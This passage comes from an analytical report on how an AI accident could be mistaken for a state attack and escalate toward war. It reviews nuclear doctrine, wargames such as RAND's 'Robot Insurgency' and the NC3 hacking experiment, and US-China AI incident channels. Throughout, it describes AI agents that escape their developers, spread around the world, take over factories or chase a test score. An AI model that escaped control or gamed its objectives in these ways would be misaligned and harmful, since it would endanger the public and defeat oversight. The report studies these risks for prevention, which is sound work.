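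Both sides cite the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, burned Kuwait's oil wells or supported terrorism. Bush had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons whatever happened. The threat may still have deterred a chemical attack, because Iraq did not use its chemical weapons and its foreign minister later told a UN inspector that it had feared nuclear retaliation. But the threat did not stop Iraq from burning the oil wells.

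AI accidents shift this argument in the critics' favour, because ambiguity adds to the danger of an accident and deters very little. A threat can only deter someone who is deciding whether to act, not an AI agent pursuing a test score or a company that doesn't know its agent has escaped. A threat might make governments supervise their companies more strictly, but they already have better reasons to do that.

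As a compromise, nuclear powers could stay ambiguous about how they would respond to deliberate attacks but declare that they would not answer accidents with nuclear weapons. The best objection is that an attacker could disguise an attack as an accident. A state that wanted to cripple an enemy's grid could release an AI agent through a private company and then claim the release was accidental. Governments could reduce this problem by limiting the assurance to states that report the accident at once, help to shut the system down and let investigators see the company's records. An attacker could fake some of this, but it would be difficult.

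### What sceptics take from the record

No state has ever answered a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Sceptics think this is because states are reluctant to do so. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States responded with sanctions and, later, criminal charges. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found a similar reluctance to escalate among the American public in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019). When they presented people with hypothetical attacks that had comparable effects, support for military retaliation was lower if the attack was a cyberattack.

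This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no state has responded to anything with nuclear weapons since 1945, and no cyberattack has caused the mass deaths that the American policy seems meant to cover.

Russia's war in Ukraine is a harder test, because Ukraine has hit the kind of target that Russian policy singles out. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that gives early warning of nuclear missiles. In June 2025 drones smuggled into Russia in lorries destroyed or damaged at least ten long-range bombers, some of a type that carries nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 policy also allowed it to treat an attack by Ukraine as a joint attack with Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters. Russia used no nuclear weapons either time. It knew who had attacked and roughly why, and it had no reason to think that an American first strike was coming. A radar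 that failed without explanation might have alarmed Moscow more than one that Ukraine had openly tried to destroy.

Even so, these cases show that meeting the written conditions for nuclear use doesn't make it probable. The published policies allow leaders to use nuclear weapons, but leaders have strong reasons not to.

### What would settle the question

Some of the uncertainty is impossible to remove. According to an essay in the Texas National Security Review, deterrence, credibility and resolve are almost impossible to observe or measure, and nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different policy. Exercises in which participants face nuclear choices give some evidence of how people reason, but not of what a president would do.

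Governments could remove the remaining uncertainty by answering questions they have so far avoided. The most useful answer would be whether an accident can ever count as a "strategic attack". Russia could also say whether its condition about critical sites covers cyber intrusions, and the United States could say which of its two reviews is in force. Congress has an opportunity to ask. On 24 November 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth asking for details of the nuclear strategy review by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. The administration must also give Congress a summary of any change to its guidance for using nuclear weapons 60 days before the change takes effect. Any mention of AI accidents in that summary would be the first official sign that planners had considered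 them.

A promise to leave NC3 alone would address the most dangerous kind of misunderstanding. It would have to cover espionage as well as sabotage, since the victim can't tell them apart, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give up such valuable targets. A rival would also find the promise hard to verify. Acton thought states would have to start with measures they could take alone, chiefly making sure that someone considers the risk of escalation when officials choose targets and design satellites. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would also help, but it would be expensive and take many years.

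In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement close to what an AI accident would require. They promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, but it doesn't cover China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also banned interference with the satellites and other systems that each side used to check compliance, but it expired in February 2026.

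## What do tabletop exercises show?

No government has had to respond to a mid-scale AI disaster, but researchers can make up a scenario and watch how experienced people respond. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis to players who take the roles of ministers or senior advisers. The players discuss the crisis and recommend a response, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. "Wargame" is a wider term that also covers simulations lasting a week or more, in which umpires decide what each side's moves achieve.

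Tabletop exercises are useful for finding gaps in planning. If several groups of officials all want to call someone in Beijing and don't know whom, a government can fix that before a real crisis. But exercises are a poor way to estimate probabilities. A few peaceful games prove little, as do a few real incidents that end peacefully. Even thousands of games would only show how players behave, which may differ from how presidents would behave in a real crisis.

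A game's purpose also affects what its results can show. War on the Rocks, an American website on defence, distinguishes games designed to train people from games designed to answer a question. A designer who wants to teach players about a danger will make sure they meet it, so their meeting it is not evidence that the danger is likely in reality.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The exercise closest to a mid-scale AI disaster is the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, in two-hour sessions with players acting as the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In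 the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former American government officials, seven of them from the top level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first turn, their advice depended on whom they suspected:

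- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

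The players thought the United States could not both mobilise against China and ask it for help with an escaped AI system. They also said not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. They thought some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. Such measures could also help a president politically, because they are a visible alternative to retaliation.

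In the second turn, all four groups thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and wished a back channel for it already existed. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. In every group, at least some players wanted plans to rapidly develop AI to defend against AI attacks. A disaster caused by runaway AI led players to ask for both cooperation with a rival and more AI, a mix like the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

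Smith and colleagues don't report how many players wanted to strike China before they learned the truth, the figure that matters most for the risk of war. Players also received the truth on schedule, with official confirmation, whereas in the Hugging Face case finding it depended on OpenAI searching its own records. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise couldn't show whether China would distrust the American account or refuse to help. RAND designed the exercise to find out which capabilities and plans the players thought they lacked, and it would probably have gotten a long list from any scenario.

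### Other invented crises

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting its own failure. Players also struggled to say when a growing number of attacks becomes a national crisis. Either problem could delay an honest explanation to a foreign government.

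In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so the government loses the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

Players made some similar requests in RAND's "Viral Uplift" exercises, which used a biological scenario. They wanted better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where players had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

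*AI National Security Scenarios*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The paper urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but calls its findings preliminary.

### Intelligence Rising and AI 2027

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed, lets players race to develop AI before anything has gone wrong, whereas crisis exercises usually begin afterward. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to at most two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. It also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows what has to be invented before what. The facilitator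 then resolves all the moves at once.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements that then came under strain. In the games, an unexpected crisis could change the whole course of AI development. They also describe the difficulty of aligning company and government interests.

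These lessons are the reflections of three senior facilitators, not a count of what happened in the games. One stated purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and its rules create race-like conditions, so it is unsurprising that racing turned out to be harmful. The finding about crises is less obviously a product of the game's design, but it doesn't establish whether a crisis makes teams more likely to cooperate or to speed up. To learn that, the facilitators would have to introduce a disaster in a randomly chosen half of the games and compare the results with those of the other half.

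The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, also offers a tabletop exercise. The group drew on roughly 25 exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, its scenario of an AI race between the United States and China. No systematic record of those exercises seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often the players raced, made a deal or fought.

### Experiments with comparison groups

Experimental wargames provide better evidence because researchers run the same crisis many times and change one part of it at random. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used this method to study cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (NC3).

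The researchers divided 580 people into 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour has seized a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous crisis, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The researchers told some teams that they could probably hack the neighbour's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and stop it from launching its weapons. They told others that the neighbour could do this to them, that both sides could do it, or that neither could.

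| What the team was told | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only it could hack the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides could hack each other | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour could hack it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

Much earlier research predicted that vulnerable states would be the most dangerous, because they might use their weapons before losing control of them. In the game, vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that could hack the neighbour were more aggressive, and often combined the hack with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. In the second crisis, about 30% of the teams that lacked this ability still included the hack in their plans.

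Some vulnerable teams tried to protect themselves by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. Either choice would make a later accident more dangerous.

This is evidence against the fear that a state with compromised NC3 would rush to strike first. But the players learned of the weakness from a briefing, while Acton's worry is closer to a state seeing its warning systems fail without explanation during a war. The finding about overconfidence may matter more after an AI disaster. A government that had just seen how well AI could break into networks might conclude that its own AI could disable a rival's missiles, which would put it in the position of the most aggressive teams.

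The researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one is likely to be. They thought such a hack would be realistic only against a highly centralised system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper by Schneider, argues that such centralisation can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

The percentages for nuclear use also depend on a few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% means roughly six teams and 11% roughly three. The 0% result doesn't rule out a 5% chance of nuclear war, which would be alarmingly high. If 50 teams without the hack played the second crisis and each had a 5% chance of using nuclear weapons, there would be about an 8% chance that none would use them.

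*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game built around an AI accident. The players were 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams that advised the American president. In the game, an American aircraft carrier group faces many small boats from China's maritime militia near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfires and causes casualties among the militia.

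The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended before the accident. With only 48 teams, a modest effect could have gone undetected. After the accident, the researchers varied whether China sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and this did affect the teams' choices.

Teams that had taken aggressive actions before the accident were also more likely to do so afterwards (94%) than teams that had tried to calm the situation (65%). An accident during a confrontation might therefore do little to change the minds of people who already favour force. But all the players represented the country whose weapon had misfired, and they knew it was a mistake. The game doesn't show how Chinese leaders would have reacted, because the researchers had written China's response in advance.

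### Language models as advisers

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, now long outdated, simulate teams of players. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the newer two, matched the human players on about half of the 21 possible actions. The simulated players rarely disagreed. Describing them all as pacifists, or all as "aggressive sociopaths", did not significantly change the results.

Games from 2026 gave conflicting results. Kenneth Payne had AI models reflect on a nuclear crisis, forecast the other side's move and then act. He called the results "sobering", according to a War on the Rocks commentary, which warns against concluding from them that AI will inevitably make military decisions more dangerous. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation because of Payne's work and an earlier study. Instead, their AI players staged nuclear demonstrations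 but avoided war over a border dispute. League and Dawson think nobody yet knows what causes models to escalate. Until somebody does, a president who consulted a model in a crisis couldn't be sure whether its advice came from the facts or from how an aide had worded the question.

### American players and imaginary stakes

Americans usually play the Chinese leaders in these games. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University, describes a Taiwan crisis game in which one team played China against two versions of the American National Security Council. The China team backed down against a council of people, who seemed ready to fight, but attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced an AI council that signalled a wish to avoid confrontation. This is weak evidence that restraint invites aggression, because the China team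 consisted of Americans. The institute acknowledges that they may have assumed Chinese leaders think as they do, an error called mirror imaging. A single comparison could also have come out differently by chance.

Players can reach different conclusions when they take another country's side, even when most of them are American. War on the Rocks describes a Taiwan game in which mostly US-based players, including former officials, played Beijing's side. They found ways to pursue unification with far less force than the invasion that dominates American planning. Among the experiments, 71% of the players in the NC3 game were American, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours the American perspective.

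Players in a game don't risk losing a real city or election, but they can still become absorbed. Thomas Schelling recalled games so immersive that participants thought of the events as real or possibly real. The structure of a team can also create restraint that a real government lacks. One player in the NC3 game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, whereas an American president can order a nuclear strike without his advisers' consent.

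Published games are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Girven, who works on RAND's AI crisis exercises, said that RAND alone had run them 52 times across nine scenarios. The "Robot Insurgency" report covers four of those runs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that military universities and think tanks keep much of their knowledge about wargaming to themselves. A government is especially unlikely to publish a game in which its officials' mistakes led to war.

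### What recurs, and how to test it

The most consistent finding is that players respond to what they believe about the rival. RAND's players changed their advice completely depending on who they thought was responsible. The teams in the carrier game responded to China's posture, and the Americans playing China responded to signals from Washington. In the NC3 game, which kept the rival the same, a new weapon could also change players' behaviour.

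Players were also reluctant to start a nuclear war but eager to use powerful technology. Teams used nuclear weapons in only 9% of games in the more dangerous NC3 crisis, and most wanted to restore the status quo. Yet most teams that could hack the neighbour did so, and some players in every RAND group wanted AI-enabled defences. This modestly supports two of the expectations about an AI disaster, that governments would avoid a major war and that they would want more AI afterwards. The evidence for cooperation is weaker. RAND's players wanted China's help, but nobody played China, so the exercise couldn't test whether it would agree. The agreements in Intelligence Rising were often fragile.

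None of these games tested the central question of whether leaders would treat an AI accident as an attack. A suitable experiment would give every team the same disaster but randomly vary the evidence. Some teams would see clear signs of an accident, and others would see signs that fit either an accident or a Chinese attack. All of them would choose a response before learning the cause. People with experience of Chinese policymaking would play China against live American teams. The researchers would announce in advance what they planned to measure, and they would publish every run.

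Such an experiment would have to be large. If 20% of teams would recommend military retaliation after clear signs of an accident and 40% after ambiguous ones, a test would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. At five players a team, that is 800 people on the American side alone, more than in the whole NC3 study. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls on governments, funders and think tanks to invest in experimental wargames about AI and nuclear decisions, but few research groups could afford one this large.

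As a simpler first step, RAND could add a vote on retaliation to its next run of "Robot Insurgency." Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the game and may let players trace the attack quickly. If each player voted before the second turn and RAND published the votes, it would have a first count of how many experienced Americans would have struck the wrong country.

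## Can crisis communication stop an escalation?

Players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" game wished they had a back channel to Beijing once they knew that runaway AI agents had attacked Los Angeles. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. For this channel to stop an escalation, the country the AI system came from would have to say that the system was its own and that nobody had ordered the attack. The attacked country's government would have to receive and believe this message before it retaliated.

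A warning can fail even if the sender is honest and prompt. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used for ordering a nuclear launch. Norway had told the Russian government weeks earlier about the rocket, which carried scientific instruments, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Governments can also be slow to explain what happened. On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile without a warhead flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. The two nuclear rivals have a military hotline, but by most accounts India didn't use it. India acknowledged the launch two days later, blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and refused Pakistan's request for a joint inquiry. Pakistan had not retaliated by then, so the delay did no harm, but India's communication had little to do with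 Pakistan's restraint.

After an AI accident, the government that should send the message may not know it has anything to report, just as OpenAI at first did not know about the Hugging Face attack. Chinese scholars also worry that a rival could mistake such an accident for an attack. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes this risk to mistrust between major powers. A Chinese expert has given a similar warning, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

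### Why a guilty government would say the same

A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, because that might spare it from retaliation. Game theorists call such a statement "cheap talk", since it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Suppose the injured government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival ordered the attack. An innocent rival would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time. A denial should then lower the injured government's estimate only to 47%.

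Suppose that an innocent rival would open its records to investigators 70% of the time and a guilty one only 10%. If the rival opens them, the chance that it is guilty falls from 50% to about 13%. If it refuses, the chance rises to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an innocent government makes itself look guilty by protecting its secrets.

The developer's records, which settled the Hugging Face case, are probably the best evidence, and they can also show what task people had given the agent. But it is harder to prove from records that nobody ordered the harm than to prove whose system it was, because an intelligence officer could have given the order in person.

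A shutdown is faster, and the victim can see the attack stop. But a guilty government might also stop once it had done enough damage, and an instant shutdown could suggest that somebody had been in control all along. A shutdown is more persuasive if it also harms the side that carries it out, for instance if the developer switches off every copy of the model, including those that paying customers or the armed forces rely on. If the system has escaped onto foreign servers, its developer could instead tell the victim how to find and disable the copies, which would reveal information that an attacker would want to keep secret.

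A government can also admit something against its own interest, by naming the company, accepting liability and offering to pay. India dismissed three air force officers over the stray missile, but only in August 2022, five months after the accident. Strong evidence usually takes time to produce, so the government should probably use its first message to say what it knows and ask for time. If it confidently blames a software error and has to change its story three days later, its rival will trust the second version less.

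A partly false admission may be worse than a vague one. In early February 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing expressed regret and said the balloon was a Chinese civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials were convinced that it carried surveillance equipment, and a fighter shot it down on 4 February. Months later, General Mark Milley, the top American officer at the time of the incident, said high winds could have pushed it off its route. Beijing's most important claim, that nobody had meant to send the balloon over the United States, may therefore have been true, but it came with an account of the balloon's purpose that American officials were sure was false.

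### What the superpowers promised each other

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covered nuclear accidents and missile launches as well as interference with warning systems. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Each side also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. They agreed to send urgent messages over the hotline they had set up in 1963.

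Two of these terms would suit AI well. A state had to report an incident even if it could not explain it, so it could not delay the report until it had finished investigating. It also had to try to stop the harm. But the agreement had no inspectors, and each government judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two countries signed on 25 May 1972, dealt with the more ordinary danger that ships and aircraft shadowing each other would collide or seem to attack. Crews had to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals. They could not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships to simulate an attack, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Each navy would normally announce dangerous exercises three to five days ahead, and the two would meet every year to review how well the rules worked. The agreement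 could not prevent incidents that a government wanted, such as in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, thinks the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on it. Militaries would share information about their deployed AI-enabled systems and notify each other of accidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime. Officers can't observe how much of a drone's behaviour is autonomous the way they can see a ship turning, and it is hard to signal that a software action was accidental.

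Horowitz also acknowledges that governments might refuse, because telling a rival how a system failed could reveal what it can do, or help the rival make its own systems more reliable and therefore more effective. He thinks the easiest measures to agree on would make AI safer without making it more capable, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to do this technically. His proposal is about military systems, so it would help if an autonomous patrol boat fired without orders, but an AI agent that escaped from a company would need a separate agreement.

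### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had an agreement on military safety at sea since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2014 they signed memoranda on safe encounters and on notifying each other of major military activities. They added rules for aircraft in 2015, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

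These arrangements don't oblige anyone to answer a call. After the EP-3 collision in April 2001, American officials tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts in the first hours. The defence ministries had no direct line then. They had one by 2023, but when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call just after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, Beijing declined, saying later that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China had suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have rarely used it.

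Analysts usually give two explanations for why Beijing leaves crisis calls unanswered. Chinese officers may not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position, which takes time, and Beijing treats military contact as a favour that it can withdraw when Washington offends it. Some Chinese strategists also think that a reliable hotline would encourage American ships and planes to take more risks near China. An AI accident that killed people in China would give Beijing all of these reasons not to answer.

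Crisis calls have sometimes gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, because American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. Milley later told the Senate that he had assured Li the United States was not planning one. No attack came, so China could see afterwards that he had told the truth. A message about an AI accident would be harder to check, because the harm would already have happened.

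### The AI talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, they reached very limited consensus and no agreement. The delegations had different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as part of an effort to steady the whole relationship and put its foreign ministry in charge. The United States sent officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. In August, a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

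A channel between governments can disappear without either one deciding to close it if it depends on particular officials. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration that followed, and neither did the State Department post that had helped to lead it.

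Talks became possible again after Trump visited China in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

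Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September each government published its own list of the agreements. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
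|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Not listed | To conclude "as soon as possible" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Unless everyone understands that the American term covers AI in general, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that a fairly ordinary agent was not "super intelligence" and that the channel did not cover it.

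The missing memorandum probably matters more. Beijing proposed it, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cites the South China Morning Post. A military working group discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers also met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Existing military channels are suited to collisions between ships or planes, but Kommersant's experts doubt that these channels could handle a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

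On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that Washington wanted the AI dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which could help each judge whether the other's account of an accident was plausible.

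Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he gave a narrower version later in the interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not specifically mention military decisions.

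If the understanding holds, it could make an admission more believable. A government that said its weapon had started a major attack by itself would be admitting that it had broken a promise between presidents, which a lying government would prefer to avoid. For the same reason, an honest government might be more tempted to keep quiet. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human could then be "involved" in every decision but in practice only approve what the machine recommended.

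United Daily News reported on 21 November that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. No account of its results seems to be public. Neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is working, and on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two had agreed to establish.

### What the governments still have to decide

The September texts do not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

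The experts VOA interviewed suggested very different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare intrusion would have met that threshold if they had happened in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. None of the publicly known accidents of 2026 did that much damage.

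A low reporting threshold seems better, although it would create more work and embarrassment. If a government had already reported 20 small accidents, and its rival had been able to check some of them, the rival would have more reason to believe a report of a large one. With a high threshold, the first message over the channel might be about a disaster. The governments should also decide whether to report suspicions. Under a rule that required confirmation first, the United States could have stayed silent about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

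Triolo told VOA that before the two countries could report serious AI incidents to each other, both would have to require major AI companies to report them to their own governments. Existing reporting deadlines vary widely. A law that California passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules from the same year give network operators only hours to report major cybersecurity incidents, but they mainly concern harm to an operator's own systems, so a laboratory whose agent had attacked somebody else might not think they applied.

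The channel also needs people on duty at all hours who can receive a message and know whom to tell. Triolo expects it to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union solved the staffing problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. Under the New START treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Almost all were routine, which kept the staff in practice.

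The AI channel came out of trade talks, and Bessent and He have many other disputes to discuss. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The meeting went ahead, but a worse trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue, as Pelosi's visit interrupted military contacts. Staff who handled only incidents would be less exposed to such disputes, though either president could still order them to stop.

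Secrecy may be the hardest problem. A useful warning about an escaped agent would include how it breaks into computers, and the recipient could use that method itself. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Trump told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was leading, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The governments could first share what a victim needs most urgently, such as the addresses the agent is using and the kinds of systems it attacks, and leave out how the model works. That would help contain the damage but do less to prove that nobody had ordered the attack.

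### How much difference a channel could make

Supporters mostly claim that a channel would help a little and have few downsides. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, bases its case on earlier US–China dialogues, which lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides benefited. It proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks. Reviewing small incidents together could also help engineers from both countries learn which of the other side's explanations they could trust.

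Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talking could help each government understand the dangers. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A notification channel does not require global governance, but the administration might resist the inspections that would make the channel's messages easier to believe.

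A crisis channel could also do harm. A government that trusted it might take silence as proof of guilt when the other side did not know about the accident. Regular test messages and a habit of saying "we are still checking" would reduce this danger. An attacker could use the channel to send false reassurances and delay the victim's response. That danger is harder to remove, but the injured government could accept help through the channel while keeping its forces ready.

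The channel would matter most to a government that had not yet decided what to do. Austria-Hungary's leaders in 1914 would probably have ignored any message from Belgrade, while China's leaders in 1999 kept the embassy bombing from escalating without believing the American explanation. But after an AI disaster, a president might have some advisers calling for a strike and others asking to wait another day. If China sent a working method of stopping the agent, the second group could propose using it instead of only asking for more time.

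## Do disasters reconcile rival states?

Earthquakes, floods and epidemics hit hostile countries far more often than nuclear accidents do, so they are a fairer test of whether a shared disaster reconciles enemies. Researchers call this field of study disaster diplomacy.

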